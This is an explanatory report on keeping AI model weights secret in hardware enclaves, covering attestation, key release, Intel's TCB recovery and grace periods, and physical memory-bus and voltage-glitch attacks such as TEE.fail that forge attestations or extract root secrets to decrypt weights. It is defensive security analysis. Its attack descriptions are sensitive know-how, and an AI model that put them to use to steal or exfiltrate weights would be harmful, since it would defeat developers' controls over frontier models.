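# Repairable enclaves and irreversible leaks of AI model weights

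## Model weights, enclaves and what a break can expose

A neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, and a plan for calculating with them, called the architecture. Training sets the weights, and together with the architecture they are enough to run the model. A company that wants to run its model on machines it does not control, such as a cloud provider's servers or a customer's data centre, can keep the weights encrypted until they reach a secure enclave, a protected area of the hardware whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read. Enclaves sometimes fail, and their makers plan for this by issuing an update, replacing keys and no longer trusting machines that lack the update. These steps do not remove any copy of the weights that somebody made in the meantime.

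### What the weights are and why they must be readable

The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes, so a trillion parameters take up two terabytes. In a study of how to protect weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) likewise put the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4 in the terabytes. It said this size helps defenders, because a large transfer is easier to notice or block. But a one-gigabit connection running at full speed can still carry two terabytes in about four and a half hours.

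A thief who gets the weights avoids nearly all the expense of making them. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. To run a stolen model, the thief also needs only computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and the architecture, which an expert might work out from the structure of the weights. The thief can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

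Encryption protects weights well on a disk or in transit across a network, but not while the model runs. To produce an answer, the computer multiplies the weights by numbers that represent the user's text, which requires the actual values of the weights. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on encrypted data, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed that AI models require. Any machine that runs the model therefore holds the weights in plaintext (readable form) somewhere in its memory.

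### Enclaves and attestation

On an ordinary computer, the operating system can read the memory of every program. On a cloud server, the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among several customers, can also do this. The machine's administrator, or an intruder who has taken over the administrator's account, can therefore read whatever runs on it.

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, prevents that access. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, blocks reads from outside, even by the operating system, and disables debugging tools that would let an observer follow the program. Enclaves range from part of a process, as in Intel's SGX, to a whole virtual machine, as in Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. The protection has to be in hardware because an attacker who controls the operating system could switch off software protection.

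Large models do most of their calculation on accelerators such as graphics processors (GPUs), which are physically separate from the main processor, so the protected area has to include them. Some accelerators, including NVIDIA's H100, have enclave features and decrypt data only within their own memory. A designer can also connect an accelerator without such features to an enclave on the main processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this arrangement "is not airtight", since the data cross from processor to accelerator unencrypted. Their guide does not cover the connections between accelerators. These connections matter a lot for a frontier model, because two terabytes of weights would fill the memory of 25 H100s at 80 gigabytes each, and parts of the calculation pass constantly between them.

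Isolation alone is of little use to a remote developer, who cannot see whether the machine contains an enclave or an ordinary program posing as one. Attestation addresses this with a statement, signed by the hardware, that identifies which code is running, on what kind of chip and at which patch level. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft report from the US standards institute NIST, describes how it works. As a protected virtual machine starts, the hardware records measurements of the firmware, the operating system and the application code. Each measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data changes. The hardware puts the measurements into a report and signs it with the attestation key, a private key that the processor's manufacturer vouches for. A remote verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with the values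 it expects.

A valid attestation shows that the expected code was loaded. It doesn't show whether that code has bugs or whether the chip isolates memory as its maker intended. For these, the developer relies on the trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the enclave's guarantees to hold. For a large model, the TCB includes the processor and its firmware, the accelerators and their drivers, the program that loads the weights, and every library inside that program. The tools that built the program matter as well. If an intruder inserts malicious code during the build and the developer then approves the result, the measurements will still match.

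### From encrypted file to running model

Suppose a developer lets a bank run a proprietary model on the bank's own servers. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* sets out who may see what in such a deployment. The bank should not see the weights or their keys, and the developer should have no access to the bank's data stores. The server operator should not see anything in the enclave's memory, including the weights, but can still switch the machine off. Bartock and colleagues built a small working example with an encrypted model, sample health data and an Intel TDX virtual machine in Microsoft's cloud. The weights travel from developer to enclave roughly as follows.

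1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key and places that key in a key service. The encrypted file can then sit in ordinary cloud storage. Many systems add a layer, known as envelope encryption: a second key encrypts the data key, and only the second key has to stay in the service.
2. The developer writes a release policy, which lists the approved measurements and may also require up-to-date firmware and particular hardware.
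3. The bank's operator starts the enclave and copies the encrypted weights into it. The loading program contains no secrets of its own, because anyone with the program file could dig them out. Once running, it generates a fresh pair of keys, one private and one public, and keeps the private key inside.
4. The hardware produces and signs the attestation, with the enclave's public key included in the signed content. In the NIST example a verification service run by Intel evaluates it and returns a token.
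5. The enclave forwards the token to the key service, which compares its contents with the release policy. A single mismatch ends the process. The NIST example splits this work between a key broker and a key management system, each with a policy of its own.
6. The key service encrypts the data key so that only the holder of the enclave's private key can recover it, and sends it back. The bank's server carries the message without being able to read it.
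7. The enclave recovers the data key, decrypts the weights, loads the model onto the protected accelerators and begins to answer requests.

The key service checks a signature and a set of values against the policy, and releases the key if they satisfy it, without inspecting the machine itself. Once the key is released, the developer can refuse further requests but cannot take that key back, and the readable weights are in hardware that somebody else owns.

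The people who describe enclaves are fairly open about the conditions under which they protect secrets. Bartock and colleagues write that the key stays hidden "under normal operation", on a platform that is patched and attested. NVIDIA's stated protections exclude physical attacks and side channels, which are indirect traces, such as timing, from which an attacker can infer a secret. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body whose threat model Pattern Labs and Anthropic adopt, aims to make attacks on enclaves no longer "economically or logically viable". That standard depends on what the contents are worth to the attacker. An enclave that would cost too much to break for a database of customer addresses may be worth breaking for weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce.

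### Attestation keys, storage keys and plaintext weights

People speak of an enclave being "broken" in several quite different situations, and the harm depends on which secret the attacker obtains.

An attacker who extracts the attestation key from one genuine processor can forge a report that approved code is running in a fully updated enclave, insert their own public key, and sign it. The signature is valid and the values match the policy, so the key service sends the data key to an ordinary program on the attacker's computer. The attacker never touches the bank's enclave, which may be working flawlessly throughout. To get the weights, the attacker also needs the encrypted file, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic already assume that an adversary may control the storage that holds it. The stolen attestation key contains no weights, so if the developer learns of the theft before the attacker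 uses the key, the key service can stop accepting it and the weights stay secret. If the key service checks signatures incorrectly, an attacker can use a forged report without stealing an attestation key.

Keys that protect stored data, including the data key and any key that encrypts it, are more dangerous to lose. Somebody who has the data key needs no attestation, real or forged, and can open every copy of the file encrypted with it, including copies stolen long before. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list among their risks "harvest now, decrypt later", in which an attacker takes the encrypted file today and waits for a way to open it. Encrypting the weights again under a new key does not protect a file the attacker already has. The attacker also doesn't always need to see the key. In one scenario from the guide, which involves no flaw in the enclave hardware, an intruder takes over a developer's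 administrator account at Amazon's cloud service, finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the key service's policy to give themselves permission to decrypt, and uses the service to decrypt the weights.

An attacker can also target the plaintext weights in the memory of a running enclave or accelerator. They can use side channels or a cold boot attack, in which someone with physical access cuts the power and reads what remains in the memory chips. A bug in how the enclave's program handles incoming data may let an outsider run code inside it, and an enclave mistakenly left in debug mode can be inspected. In all these cases the attacker obtains the model itself, and changing keys afterwards does not affect that copy.

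The large size of model weights gives them limited protection against memory leaks. Many leaks are slow, and extracting terabytes through one could take impractically long, but the data key that decrypts the weights is typically 32 bytes long. An attacker who can read only a little of the enclave's memory would do better to take the key and download the encrypted weights from cloud storage, which developers may guard less strictly because the weights are encrypted.

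### Leaks so far

Weights have leaked before, by simpler means than breaking an enclave. By 2024 RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably a second, of a model that was among the best at the time, citing two press reports. One concerned LLaMA, a language model that Meta was offering to researchers on request. On March 3, 2023, a week after Meta began taking requests, somebody posted a downloadable copy on the message board 4chan, and it spread through AI communities, according to a copy of The Verge's article at thevergetoday.pages.dev. In the other report, from January 2024, the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that came near GPT-4 in performance. The LLaMA leak shows how quickly leaked weights become impossible to retrieve, but it is little evidence of how well enclaves hold, since Meta was already giving out access to the model.

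No comparable theft of a closed frontier model's weights seems to have become public in 2025 or 2026, though other kinds of incident did. In April 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that a group had been using Claude Mythos Preview without permission, when Anthropic had restricted the model to about 40 companies. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. This was use of a running model, which a developer can cut off. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September US agencies said six firms based in China had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Distillation can transfer much of a model's ability, but it does not yield the weights.

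The lack of public cases is weak evidence of safety. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice, and an owner who does notice may prefer not to announce it. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on outside security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, writes that the report placed both companies at or just below level 3 of 5 on RAND's scale for protecting weights, which is enough protection against criminal groups but not against skilled government hackers. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, describes the same report but puts both companies below level 3.

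Enclaves could make theft of model weights much harder. But their makers designed them expecting flaws to turn up regularly and vendors to respond with TCB recovery, a procedure of updates and new keys that makes a platform trustworthy again. That may be enough for a bank's login keys or a company's signing certificates, but it is unclear whether it is enough for model weights, which cannot be recalled once they leak.

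## How an enclave platform is repaired after a break

Intel documents its repair procedure, TCB recovery, in detail. It aims for two rounds a year, according to *Infrastructure Setup*, its guide for operators of TDX servers. The table in Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* lists five rounds between February 2024 and February 2026, which together dealt with 24 security advisories. Sixteen of these advisories applied to Intel's fourth-generation Xeon server processors. Not all of these flaws would let an attacker read an enclave's memory.

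Typically, after someone reports a flaw, Intel writes an update and raises a version number, and the processor derives new keys that depend on that number. Intel then issues new certificates and verification data, and the parties that check attestations start refusing machines without the update.

### The update and its version number

Intel lists platform software and processor firmware among the parts of the TCB it can update in the field, and the processor's logic circuits among those it cannot. But a firmware update can work around many flaws in the circuits, as the Intel engineer Ittai Anati explained in a talk on TCB recovery (Anati (2016), in *TEE*). This firmware is mostly microcode, the low-level instructions that control how a processor carries out each command.

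*SoK: SGX.Fail* (van Schaik, Seto and colleagues), a survey of attacks on Intel's SGX enclaves and the repairs that followed, describes several such workarounds. Some attacks read data that an enclave had left in the processor's caches and buffers, so Intel's updates made the processor clear these when it leaves the enclave. Other attacks lowered the processor's voltage until it made errors inside the enclave that revealed keys. Intel's updates blocked the software controls that made this possible.

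Some flaws require more than a microcode update. For certain flaws, the operator must also turn off hyper-threading, which lets two programs share one processor core. Until then, the attestation result is "ConfigurationNeeded" instead of "UpToDate". For others, the developer must change the program inside the enclave. Intel's verification data cannot show whether the developer has done so, and the attestation result is "SWHardeningNeeded". A developer releasing weights would have to check the program's measurement to be sure it is the corrected version.

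Every updatable component has a security version number, which Intel may raise when an update fixes a security flaw. The processor then will not load microcode with a lower number, so an intruder cannot restore the flaw by reinstalling the old version. An Intel forum notice (Scott_R_Intel, in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*) defines a platform's TCB level as the list of all these numbers. Most microcode patches fix ordinary bugs, so they leave the security version number unchanged.

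### Why the keys depend on the version number

A version number in an attestation is not enough to show that a machine has been repaired, because a broken machine can report a false one. Suppose a flaw in version 7 lets an attacker extract a machine's signing key. If the machine kept that key after updating to version 8, the attacker could still use it to sign false reports that list the version as 8.

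Intel avoids this by making the keys depend on the version. The processor derives its other keys from a root secret and the security version number. Updating a machine from version 7 to version 8 therefore gives it a key the attacker has never had. Machines still on version 7 cannot compute that key, whatever their owners do to the operating system.

The calculation runs in one direction only. A common way to build such a scheme is a chain of hashes, in which H is a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse:

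K₇ = H(K₈), K₆ = H(K₇), and so on down.

A processor on version 8 receives K₈ and can compute every earlier key from it, but a processor on version 7 receives K₇ and cannot compute K₈ from it.

New versions can reach the old keys so that an update doesn't make stored data unreadable. An enclave loses its memory when the machine restarts, so it can seal data for storage on an ordinary disk, which means encrypting the data with a key that only the hardware can derive. Anati lists data migration as the reason for access to older keys. The updated enclave opens the old file and seals it again under the new key. A machine that remains on the old version cannot open the new file.

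This protects data that the enclave first seals after the update, but it does less for older data. CrossTalk and MMIO Stale Data, two of the attacks in the survey by van Schaik and colleagues, could leak sealing keys. If an attacker has stolen a sealing key and already copied a file sealed with it, the update does not protect that file. In the bank example, the file might contain the data key, which the enclave could seal on the bank's disk to avoid asking the key service for it at every restart.

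The scheme also depends on the root secret staying secret, since anyone who has it can compute the keys for every version, including future ones. heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* reports that the researcher Mark Ermolov extracted the Root Provisioning Key from an Intel processor after several years of work, although the headline calls an attack unlikely. No update can give such a chip a new root secret.

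### Certificates, verification data and refusal

Outsiders have no reason to accept the new key until Intel vouches for it. If the update changed a component in the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine, the operator has to reboot, register the machine with Intel again and fetch a new certificate. According to Intel, the certificate it issues matches the platform's patch level. On current servers this certificate covers a version-dependent key, which is used to certify the attestation key.

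The verifier also needs to know which versions are still acceptable, so Intel publishes signed verification data with the status of each TCB level, which expires 30 days after download. Operators and verifiers usually keep local copies, because Intel forbids production systems from requesting the data for every check. An old copy can therefore stay in use for some time after Intel changes the data.

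The verifier decides whether to refuse an out-of-date platform. Intel suggests that the verifier's policy check the platform's status, the date of its TCB level and any advisories that still apply to it. An out-of-date machine can still run enclaves for anyone willing to accept it, because Intel's data do not switch it off. In the bank example, the developer's key service would refuse the bank's server the next time it requested the data key, but a server that had already loaded the weights could keep using them.

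The process can also go wrong administratively. In the May 2025 round, Intel's newest data wrongly listed a BIOS update as required for some machines that needed only an update to the running system. Intel scheduled a correction for August 8, after which operators had to fetch new certificates (Scott_R_Intel, in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*). The mistake affected the most careful customers, whose verifiers had requested the strictest data.

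Intel eventually stops updating a processor. Once the baseline servicing period is over, Intel may offer further updates for a fee. At the end of the servicing lifetime, Intel no longer assesses the processor for flaws, and the processor cannot pass verification against the newest data. A developer who plans to keep weights on a customer's hardware for many years has to plan for this.

### Grace periods

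Intel allows a grace period during which a machine without the update still counts as up to date. It does this because a service could lose a large part of its users at once if verifiers refused every unpatched machine on the day of disclosure.

Under Intel's first attestation system, the same grace period applied to everybody because every check went through Intel's service. Some software vendors wanted a longer period, some a shorter one, and some none. In the current system, each verifier can choose its own. According to Intel's 2023 description, a verifier can hold back new verification data until the old data expire, or write a policy with a different limit for each customer or enclave. The verifier can also set the software library to accept expired data.

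In 2023, Intel released the new data by default about six to eight weeks after public disclosure. It now waits 12 months, although a verifier can request "early" data from the day of disclosure. For the flaws disclosed on February 10, 2026, the default changes on February 10, 2027. A verifier using the default setting in December 2026 will therefore still accept a TDX machine that lacks those fixes.

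The delays also overlap. Between February 10 and May 13, 2026, the default data still dated from the autumn 2024 recovery round, so a machine could pass as up to date while missing the three rounds Intel had completed since then.

For a time, even careful verifiers could miss a delayed security update. Beekman (2025) explains in *Act now* that Intel signed several versions of the data that were all valid at once, and that a verifier relying only on Intel's signature could not tell which was newest. The versions had once been at most six weeks apart, but the gap grew to six months with the March 2024 recovery and to 12 months with the November 2024 recovery. An infrastructure provider could therefore have put off an update for a year without its customer noticing. Beekman's employer, Fortanix, sells enclave-based security and has an interest in the point, but Intel responded in April 2025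 by starting to publish a signed list of data numbers, which lets a verifier check that the data it receives are recent enough.

A 12-month grace period makes little sense for model weights. It is meant to keep services available to many machines whose owners are slow to update. A developer with a few known customers can ask for the early data, allow no grace period, and accept that a customer who updates late will lose the model for a while.

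### AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs

AMD's SEV-SNP also ties its keys to firmware and microcode versions. Each processor derives a Versioned Chip Endorsement Key from these version numbers and a secret unique to the chip. It signs attestation reports directly with this key, whereas Intel's servers use a separate attestation key. AMD issues a separate certificate for each combination of chip and version. Once AMD has fixed a flaw, a verifier can refuse signatures from the older versions, and a machine that has not installed the fix cannot produce signatures from the newer ones.

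The operator of an AMD server can install new firmware and have the chip keep reporting the old version for a while, for instance until the new certificates are in place. The attestation report also includes the firmware version on which the virtual machine started, so a developer can tell whether the machine started on repaired firmware or received the repair while running.

NVIDIA's public documentation on its GPUs covers less of this. A verifier receives signed measurements of the GPU's firmware and driver, compares them with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each release, and checks whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates involved. These checks let a developer refuse an old driver. But NVIDIA does not seem to publish numbered rounds like Intel's, with dates after which older versions no longer count as current, or a comparable account of which GPU keys change after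 a break. This gap matters for large models because an attestation from a fully repaired Intel processor does not cover the GPUs that hold the weights.

### The timing study in SGX.Fail

Van Schaik and colleagues measured how long repairs took to reach users when SGX ran largely on ordinary PCs. Most repairs then had to come through the BIOS, because the processor set its security version number and derived its keys before the operating system started. Microcode that the operating system loaded later could close the flaw but could not change the attestation. Intel depended on motherboard and computer makers to put the microcode into a BIOS update for each product.

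The researchers downloaded every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers: ASRock, Dell, Gigabyte, HP, Lenovo and MSI. The descriptions of these updates were unreliable, so they extracted the microcode itself and found about 173,000 microcode updates. Of these, around 5,300 were the first to fix a particular attestation-breaking flaw on a particular device. For six well-known flaws, they counted the days from public disclosure until a fix was available.

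HP was the fastest manufacturer, with a median of 25 days, and Lenovo was the slowest, with a median of 125. The middle value among the manufacturers' medians was 52 days. Some product lines had the fix before the flaw was public, while others did not get it for many months.

These figures probably understate the delays. The study counted only products that eventually got a fix, and it measured only the time until the manufacturer posted it. Owners then had to install the fix themselves, and manufacturers generally advise against unnecessary BIOS updates because a failed one can damage the machine. There are also errors that overstate the delays, because manufacturers sometimes deleted old updates and the researchers had to trust the posted dates.

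For comparison, the study cites earlier work on ordinary software, in which 78.8% of publicly listed flaws had a fix by the day of disclosure. It also measured how long manufacturers took to pass on microcode updates, including those unrelated to security. The median was 61 days for Intel processors and 98 for AMD. Lenovo's median for AMD was 1,043 days, though the researchers suspected that their method had inflated it.

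Intel could also be slow. On August 9, 2022, Intel and outside researchers disclosed flaws in how processors handled certain memory-mapped devices, known as the xAPIC and MMIO issues. Two months later, affected machines still received the best attestation result. Intel had planned the recovery for March 7, 2023 at the latest, 210 days after disclosure. After van Schaik and colleagues reported their own findings, Intel moved the recovery up to November 29, 2022 for some platforms and to January 2023 for popular servers and desktops. During the delay, van Schaik's team had used the flaws to extract a master secret from the Secret Network, a blockchain that relied on SGX.

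### Run-time updates and cloud servers

Much of this no longer applies. Intel has dropped SGX from its newer consumer processors, and enclaves now run mainly on servers, where a cloud provider's professional staff can update thousands of machines without waiting for their users. Software has also reduced the need for new BIOS versions. Ten of the 16 advisories that applied to the fourth-generation Xeon did not require one.

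Since version 6.19, Linux can complete an SGX recovery without a reboot (Hansen, *Merge tag 'x86_sgx_for_6.19-rc1'*). Previously, the processor recorded its microcode version when the system first used SGX and kept that record until the next restart, so a repaired machine still attested to the old version. The operator must shut down all enclaves before the recovery and start them again afterwards, because an enclave is only as secure as the version that created it (Reshetova, 2025, *Enable automatic SVN updates for SGX enclaves*). An earlier proposal, *Support microcode updates affecting SGX*, presumes that enclaves from before the update are compromised.

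The TDX module, a piece of Intel software, manages TDX's protected virtual machines. Since Linux 7.2, an operator can replace the module while those virtual machines keep running. Hansen (2026), in *x86/tdx for 7.2-rc1*, writes that TDX users "really want this" because they can install a security update without tearing everything down. After a reboot, however, the host starts with whatever version of the module is in its BIOS, and the operator's software must load the newer one again.

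Keeping the virtual machine running is convenient, but any intruder already inside it stays there. The attestation has separate fields for the module version now running and the version at launch (Gao 2026, *Document TDX module update*). A key service that checks only the current version would accept a virtual machine that had spent months on a vulnerable module. For weights, it would be safer to check both fields and require a restart after any flaw that could have let an intruder in.

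A developer who rents a server, or places a model on a customer's server, depends on the operator to install updates, whereas the owner of a PC could install them directly. An operator who wants the weights has a reason to delay an update that fixes a flaw they could exploit, and the developer's only remedy is to refuse to release the key.

### The exposure window

The exposure window starts when somebody could first exploit a flaw and ends when the affected machines have the repair or verifiers reject them. The table shows the window's stages, with dates from three cases, including Foreshadow, a 2018 attack that could read enclave memory and steal attestation keys.

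| Point on the timeline | Who can exploit the flaw from then on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Processors with the flaw go on sale | Anyone who discovers it | Foreshadow: 2015 |
| A researcher reports it to Intel | The same people, and anyone who learns of the report | Foreshadow: January 2018 |
| Public disclosure | Anyone who can follow a technical description | Foreshadow: August 14, 2018. xAPIC and MMIO: August 9, 2022 |
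| A fix is available for the machine | The same people, until the operator installs it | Median manufacturer in SGX.Fail: 52 days after disclosure |
| The operator installs the fix | Nobody on that machine, but unpatched machines remain open | Varies by operator |
| Verifiers refuse machines without it | Nobody who needs a new key release | xAPIC and MMIO: November 2022 to January 2023. TDX flaws of February 2026: February 2027 by default |

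SGX processors had been on sale for nearly three years when Foreshadow was disclosed, which is much longer than a 52-day wait for a BIOS update. One case cannot establish how long flaws typically go undisclosed, and there is no public sign that attackers knew of Foreshadow before the researchers did. But run-time updates and stricter verifiers can shorten the time a platform is vulnerable only after a flaw is disclosed, so reducing the time before disclosure depends on someone finding and reporting the flaw sooner.

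Vendors try to find flaws before attackers do, partly by opening their designs to outside review. Google examined TDX 1.5 and found, among other things, a way to leak confidential memory from the TDX module. It concluded that confidential computing needs "iterative refinement" and further security controls around it. When such reviews find flaws, they shorten the time those flaws go undetected, but nobody can say how many remain.

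After disclosure, the median delay in installing the fix matters less than the delay on the slowest machine to get it that the verifier still accepts. An attacker who can choose which machine requests the data key will choose one without the fix, and may buy one for the purpose. The developer can prevent this by releasing keys only to machines whose operators it knows. Its exposure then depends on how fast those operators update.

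A developer can also close the window between disclosure and the fix by stopping all key releases on the day of disclosure and asking operators to shut down the enclaves that already hold weights. Customers would lose the model until the fix was in place, which could be expensive in years with several recoveries. The shutdown would also depend on the operators' cooperation.

Anati's slides from 2016 include a timeline of this kind, with the words "window of exposure" across the middle. In the example, a customer pays through a protected program before auditors have finished checking it, and limits the risk by keeping the first payment small. A model's owner cannot limit the risk in the same way, because a model cannot run on a small part of its weights. The nearest equivalent would be to put a less valuable model on a new platform first, and wait for a few rounds of recovery before trusting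 the platform with a more valuable one.

### What recovery restores

Recovery restores trust in future attestations from repaired machines. A verifier with current data can conclude from a valid report that the processor has the fixes Intel knows to be necessary. If the root secret is still safe, the verifier can also conclude that the signature depends on a key nobody could have derived on the old version. The developer can then release new secrets to the machine with about as much confidence as before anyone knew of the flaw.

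An attestation contains version numbers and measurements, but no record of whether anyone exploited the flaw before the update. If the bank's server ran a vulnerable version for four months with the weights in memory, its first attestation after the repair will look the same whether or not someone copied them.

Even this limited result requires a flaw that new microcode, firmware or software can fix, and such updates don't fix the flaws behind attacks that tap the connection between the processor and its memory chips.

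## Breaks that an update cannot repair

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers and secrets from protected virtual machines on AMD servers. Neither company plans a fix, because their enclaves are not meant to protect against physical attacks of this kind. Other researchers have extracted root secrets from AMD chips, and no update can replace those secrets.

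### Keys from the memory bus

The attack that Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe in *TEE.fail* requires physical access to a server and control of its operating system. The attacker fits an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot, and records the encrypted data that pass between memory and processor. The researchers did this for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000.

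On Intel servers, they extracted the Provisioning Certification Key, the version-dependent key that certifies a machine's attestation key. With it, they could certify attestation keys of their own and sign any report they liked without an enclave. The machine they took it from had the status "UpToDate", the best result Intel's verification can give. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 survey by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, the attack takes about 15 minutes, and one forged report passed verification even though its measurements were nonsense.

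The result on AMD was narrower. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a standard cryptographic library running inside a protected virtual machine on a Zen 5 processor, AMD's newest server design at the time, but they did not extract the key the chip uses to sign attestations. AMD handles that key in a separate security processor with its own memory, while Intel's signing programs run in enclaves that use the server's main memory. So on AMD servers, TEE.fail exposes secrets inside the virtual machine but does not by itself let the attacker forge attestations.

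Two attacks on DDR4, an older type of memory, preceded TEE.fail by a few weeks. WireTap, by some of the TEE.fail researchers, used an interposer only to listen, and obtained an Intel signing key in under 45 minutes. Battering RAM, by a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used an interposer to make two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which let the team read and write the contents of SGX enclaves. Intel's newer server processors have a stricter memory mode that attaches a check value to each piece of data, and Intel (2025) says this gives additional protection against Battering RAM. That mode does not stop an attacker from listening, and TEE.fail extended the listening attack to DDR5, the memory those processors use.

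### Memory encryption that repeats

All three attacks exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. Intel uses a standard method called AES-XTS, which encrypts each 16-byte block P at a given address as

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T,

where E is encryption with a secret key, ⊕ combines two values bit by bit, and T is a secret value that depends on the address. Nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext C crosses the memory bus twice.

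An observer can use these repetitions to build a dictionary of which ciphertext stands for which data. This is practical only when a block is likely to hold one of a few values, out of the 2¹²⁸ possible. Many signing programs are vulnerable because they look up numbers in a small table, and each lookup depends on a few bits of a secret. An observer who recognises which entry the program read learns those bits. Chuang and colleagues recovered Intel's key by watching a single signing operation.

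Intel's older PC processors varied the encryption on every write, which prevents this. But they could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel dropped the variation when it extended SGX to as much as a terabyte on servers. The encryption engine is a circuit between the processor's caches and the memory, and Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change how it encrypts.

Software can partly work around the problem. In a technical paper on memory protection, Intel (2026) suggests that programs mix fresh random values into sensitive data at each write, which takes extra storage. Intel could do this in its own signing enclaves, but every other program with secrets would have to do it too. Chuang and colleagues showed why on the Secret Network, the blockchain whose master secret van Schaik's team had obtained in 2022. They took a private key directly from the network's own enclave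 and used it to obtain the master secret again, without using Intel's keys.

The same paper rates the confidentiality of enclave memory under physical attack as "partial". Intel expects confidentiality to hold against an attacker who sees the ciphertext once, as in a cold boot attack, but not against one who watches it change. Intel says it had described these limits in 2021, and it did not give WireTap or Battering RAM an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the newer attack, which affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6. In its bulletin *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

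### From a forged attestation to the weights

Suppose the developer in the bank example allows no grace period and accepts only machines that are "UpToDate". An administrator at the bank extracts the certification key from one of the servers. A forged report signed with that key passes every check, so the key service sends the data key to a machine that has no enclave. The encrypted weights are already on the bank's disks, and the administrator can now decrypt them.

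Requiring a protected GPU as well would not necessarily help. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own, which let them pass NVIDIA's check while running a language-model application with no protection. The GPU that signed the attestation was working properly, but a verifier relies on the attested software on the main processor to report on the attached GPU. If the processor's attestation is false, the GPU's attestation could come from any computer.

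An attacker outside the bank can do the same with their own server if they can get the encrypted file and the policy accepts any genuine Intel processor. Each processor has its own key, so one theft compromises only one processor's identity. But Keysight (2025) points out that a verifier cannot tell whether a report was produced with a stolen key, and calls this "Break Once, Run Everywhere".

TCB recovery still makes the stolen key useless once verifiers reject the TCB version it belongs to. But an attacker who still has the server can install the update and extract the new key in the same way. And the attacker needs only one successful request for the data key to get the weights.

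The attacker may not have to forge anything. In the bank example, the enclave generates a private key and uses it to open the message that contains the data key. An attacker who extracted that private key and had recorded the message from the key service could open the message too. The same method could work on AMD servers, where the interposer cannot reach the attestation key. The key that Chuang and colleagues took from the Secret Network's enclave served a similar purpose to the bank enclave's private key.

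Reading the weights directly from the memory bus looks much harder. A 16-byte block holds eight two-byte weights, which makes it a poor target for a dictionary attack. Most of a large model also sits in the GPUs' memory, while the interposer intercepts traffic to the main processor's memory. It may still be possible, since a timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights through ciphertext leaks.

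### Root secrets in AMD chips

TEE.fail yields a key for one version at a time, whereas a chip's root secret yields the keys for all versions. The attack in *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021) starts by briefly lowering the voltage of AMD's security processor while it checks whether its firmware is genuine. If the drop has the right depth and timing, it causes an error and the processor accepts the attacker's firmware. The equipment cost about $42. Only about one attempt in 800 succeeded on the newest chip tested, but the equipment restarted the server and retried automatically, so a success took 46.5 minutes on average.

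AMD's chips use the kind of hash chain described earlier, with version numbers up to 255, and repeat it for each of several firmware components. Buhren and Krachenfels labelled their own firmware as version 255, and the chip gave it the key at the top of the chain, from which anyone can calculate all the others. For their third-generation EPYC processor, they derived the attestation keys for every possible combination of versions, including versions AMD had not yet released. They also published signatures that others could check against AMD's public keys.

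These keys belong to a single chip, but an attacker could buy their own processor, extract its secret at home, and use it to forge attestations to a key service anywhere in the world. The researchers proposed deriving the keys from a hash of the firmware instead of its version number, so that malicious firmware would receive useless keys. But every update, even one unrelated to security, would then change the keys, and a machine could no longer produce the keys of its earlier firmware versions.

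In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026), two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, extracted the same root secret with software alone. They began with a flaw in the security processor's first start-up code, which is part of the chip and cannot be changed after manufacture. AMD had disclosed the flaw in 2021 and dealt with it by raising the version number. An attacker could still load the old firmware and exploit the flaw, but would receive only the keys for the lowest version, which verifiers could refuse, so recovery had worked as intended.

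Shen and Qin then got around this. The root secret is stored in fuses, tiny links that the manufacturer burns permanently to record data. AMD had blocked the firmware from reading these fuses but not from burning more of them, which gave the researchers two ways to recover the secret. The attacker doesn't have to open the server's case, but needs full control of its software and the ability to replace its firmware, which many servers allow through their remote management systems.

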